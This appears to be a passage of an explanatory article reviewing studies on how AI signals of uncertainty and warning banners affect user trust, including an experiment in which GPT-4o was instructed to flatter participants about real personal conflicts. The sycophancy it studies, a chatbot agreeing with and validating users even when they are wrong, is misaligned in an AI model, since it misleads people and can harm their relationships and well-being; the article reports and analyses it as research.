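| Task | Choose the better of two cars | Rate answers on public issues | Answer medical questions |
| Sign of doubt | Red measurements | Orange statements | "I'm not sure, but" |
| Appeared mainly on errors | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Way to check | Ask the AI again | No links provided | Links and any other source |
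| Outcome | More correct choices | Less trust | Less agreement, more correct answers |

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. The car and medical experiments used questions with right answers that people could look for. A person who sees an orange highlight on a claim about gun control has no quick way to settle the question, and Li and Aral had removed the links from those answers. Their participants spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one, so the colours seem to have put people off instead of making them investigate.

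The phrases in Kim and colleagues' experiment improved accuracy, which is odd because they appeared equally often on right and wrong answers and so didn't indicate which were right. Perhaps they led people to check other sources, which did help identify the right answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because people followed fewer wrong answers.

Expressing doubt at random would be much less useful in an assistant that is usually right. When half the answers are wrong, doubt helps if it reduces agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones. When only one answer in ten is wrong, the reduction for wrong answers has to be more than nine times the reduction for right ones. An accurate assistant therefore has to be selective about when it says "I'm not sure".

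### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

General warnings are easy to add, and lawmakers in California and New York have considered them for companion chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. Each of 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

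A control group saw no warning. The other participants saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the other two, in standard deviations.

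| | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The effects on perceived objectivity and on people's belief that they were in the right are almost the same size, however, so the contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The data can't rule out a reduction of up to about 0.2 in that belief, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be the smallest effect that mattered. The evidence that warnings fail to encourage reconciliation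 is stronger, at least for the third banner, where any benefit was probably below 0.1.

The result is still discouraging, because the warnings didn't make people feel less understood or validated, and those feelings may be how flattery works. The warnings were also vague. Someone told that a chatbot "may agree with you" can accept this in general and still believe the chatbot is right to agree with her about a particular argument. A "false" tag on a headline is harder to dismiss this way because it applies to one claim.

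Other general notices have been no more effective. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. In Li and Aral's experiment, an explanation of how AI search works, including its tendency to misrepresent facts, had no effect on trust. The explanation also praised the technology's safeguards, so the two messages may have cancelled each other out.

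### Changing the answers themselves

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that developers should improve the chatbot's behaviour instead of relying on warnings. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists rules from one version that are directly relevant to these problems, including "Express uncertainty", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't be sycophantic".

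According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec also commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This matters for sycophancy because people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them, so a company that simply maximised use would have a reason to make its chatbot flatter them.

Such rules can apply to individual answers, which a banner can't. But a rule to express uncertainty helps users only if the model is more uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong.
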